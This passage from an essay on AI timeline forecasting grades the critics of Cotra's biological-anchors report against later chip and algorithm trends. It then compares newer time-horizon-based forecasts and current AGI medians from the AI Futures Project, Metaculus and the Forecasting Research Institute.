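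The aggressive scenario's deadline is less than three months away. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so that deadline was almost certainly too early.

### How have the critics done?

Barnett's 2022 essay, *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, argued for a later and more uncertain date. He expected the price of computation to halve only every three to four years, and saw about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. He suggested similar caution about algorithms. Chips have improved faster than either of them expected. Crox cites gains of 35% to 60% a year in computation per dollar, which halves the price every 1.5 to 2.3 years. One person who replied to Barnett had suggested that AI developers' costs can fall faster than those of computing in general because they buy specialised chips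 and use less precise arithmetic. But Barnett was objecting to a fifty-year forecast, and progress in chips could still slow down. Another commenter pointed out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, far faster than the world economy grows.

Barnett was right that Cotra's forecast left out some of her uncertainty. She had used single estimates for chip prices, algorithms and spending, so the final distribution didn't include her uncertainty about them. Barnett thought that adding it would make the forecast wider and, combined with his forecast of slower chip progress, later. A commenter replied that it should also make AGI before 2030 more likely. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AGI by the present median date.

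Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, kept Cotra's method and changed her inputs. She had assumed that a transformative system would need ten times as many operations per second as a brain, while his best guess was about a third of the brain's number. He also assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, a gain of 1.5 to 1.7 times a year. In his version, the median date at which developers could afford transformative AI was 2036, though his own view, allowing for wars, financial crises and other things outside the model, was 2041. Of all the critics, he came closest to identifying the actual error, but his rate of algorithmic progress was still only about half the measured one.

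Hobbhahn disagreed with Cotra in one way that pointed to a later date, because he expected chip prices to fall more slowly than she assumed. He withdrew that objection in 2023, after work with Epoch showed that chips were improving faster once he accounted for less precise arithmetic. By then his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier, and he thought there was a substantial probability that AI able to automate most jobs would arrive before 2026. It did not, which counts somewhat against his later, more confident view.

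Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, argued that Cotra's model, though complicated, depended on one assumption, that Moore's law (the steady improvement of computer chips) would continue. With enough chips, even rerunning evolution eventually becomes affordable. Alexander thinks this objection fails because developers seem on course to reach AGI before Moore's law runs out. Nostalgebraist also questioned, almost in passing, how far anyone should trust the forecast for algorithms, which turned out to contain the largest error.

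Yudkowsky made two claims that can be graded separately. One was that a scaled-up GPT-3 would level off at around a GPT-4's ability. Nobody has tested this, because developers changed their training methods as they scaled up, but models have gone far beyond GPT-4. METR estimates a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, January 2026) and 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). A defender of Yudkowsky could say that chain of thought and reinforcement learning were the new ideas that plain scaling needed. Alexander disagrees. He sees only one break in the trend since 2020, which came in 2024 when models began to reason at length before answering, and he doesn't think it is the kind of paradigm shift Yudkowsky had in mind.

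Yudkowsky also claimed that Cotra's forecast was too late, and on present evidence he was right. Alexander reads him as arguing that either deep learning succeeds early or researchers find something better before the 2050s. It looks as though deep learning is succeeding early, which Yudkowsky had doubted it would.

Critics who expected AGI later because they thought it needs more than compute are harder to grade. Lin doubted in *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* that the architectures of 2022 would scale to AGI. Developers have kept scaling similar architectures with good results, but her claim is about AGI, so it can't be settled until somebody builds AGI or progress stops. Kannegieter's evidence that AI could not reason abstractly no longer holds. His argument that adding researchers brings little extra progress has not had a clear test, because companies have increased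 compute and staff at the same time.

| Critic | Objection | Direction claimed | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | A scaled-up GPT would flatten near GPT-4 level | AGI needs a new idea, no date | Probably wrong, though nobody has tested it exactly |
| Yudkowsky, 2021 | The forecast is too late | Earlier | Looks right, but by a route he doubted |
| Barnett, 2022 | Chips will improve more slowly | Later | Wrong so far |
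| Barnett, 2022 | Single estimates hide uncertainty | Wider | Right, and the surprise was on the early side |
| Lin, 2022 | Existing architectures may not scale to AGI | Later | Open, though scaling has continued |
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | Algorithms improve faster than assumed | Earlier | Right, and still too cautious |
| Hobbhahn, 2022 | Chip prices will fall more slowly | Later | Wrong, and he withdrew it |
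| Nostalgebraist, early 2020s | Everything depends on Moore's law | Less certain | Has not mattered so far |
| Nostalgebraist, early 2020s | The algorithm forecast has a weak basis | Less certain | Right, and the largest error |
| Kannegieter, 2023 | AI cannot reason abstractly | Later | Wrong on the evidence he gave |
| Kannegieter, 2023 | Extra researchers add little | Later | Open |

The last column contains two kinds of grades. Some concern whether chips got cheaper or algorithms more efficient, which anyone can check, and on those questions Cotra's critics who argued for faster growth were right. Others concern whether her date was too late, which Alexander judges by what informed people now expect. If AGI arrives in 2052, her median will have been exactly right, and Yudkowsky and Hobbhahn will have been wrong about the date despite being right about algorithms.

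Crox's re-run has the same weakness. He chose the compute requirement after seeing what the AI of 2024 could do, so his result shows that Davidson's model can produce a date around 2030, but not that anyone could have used it to get that date in 2020. Karnofsky had also warned readers of his blog, Cold Takes, that transformative AI might take much more or much less time for reasons the report left out, and the six years since 2020 have not ruled out either possibility.

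### Why do newer models use time horizons?

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, still forecasts from effective compute but no longer uses the brain to estimate how much is required. It extends the relationship between existing models' effective compute and time horizons to longer tasks, chooses the horizon at which AI could take over a company's programming, and uses the effective compute at that horizon as the requirement. Forecasters can check this estimate whenever METR tests a new model, but they can't test a biological anchor until training runs reach it.

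This still leaves a lot to judgement. In December 2025, Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, was unsure whether AI would need a horizon of one month or 100 years. Starting from 16 hours, it takes 3.4 doublings to reach a working month and 13.6 to reach 100 working years. Those two requirements are 3.4 years apart if horizons double every four months, and six years apart if they double every seven months.

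The forecast also depends on the shape of the curve. Kokotajlo prefers one in which each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before, reasoning that AI able to beat people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. With that curve, the model gave 2029 for automated programming. When each doubling took the same amount of effective compute, it gave 2034, or 2030 at the faster pace seen since 2024. He also worried that METR would have stopped measuring horizons by 2027 because long tasks are so expensive to build. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

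### Where do the forecasts stand now?

According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario roughly followed the dates Kokotajlo thought most likely when the group began writing it. The group has since moved its dates both earlier and later. In December 2025 it published a new model that put full automation of programming three to five years later than the old one did. About two of the five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the programming, partly because the old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Slower growth in compute and staff, the need for compute to run experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs added about a year each. The group said these changes to the model had moved its views more than new evidence had.

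Lifland, a co-author, distrusted the old model, which gave December 2028 for an AI that programs better than the best people, and put his own median at 2030. The new model gave December 2031. Judged by the new model, his adjustment was in the right direction but too small.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, partly because METR had updated its tests. An automated coder is AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers, so it may arrive well before AGI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still, and the group said better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

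Other forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AGI would exist, defining it as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, June 2026). The typical panellist gave an 80% chance that it would happen before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting events. Without that assumption the medians would be later, because a 50% chance under the assumption is only a 40% chance overall.

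| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Crox, 2025 | Full economic automation | About 2030 (average of scenarios) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 |

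The Metaculus dates come from its public list of questions on AGI, where about 1,900 people had forecast the first general AI system. Different definitions explain part of the gap between 2032 and 2050, because a panellist who expects AI to match most professionals by 2035 might still think it will take much longer to outperform the best tenth in every occupation. The panel may also be too slow to react, since the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.
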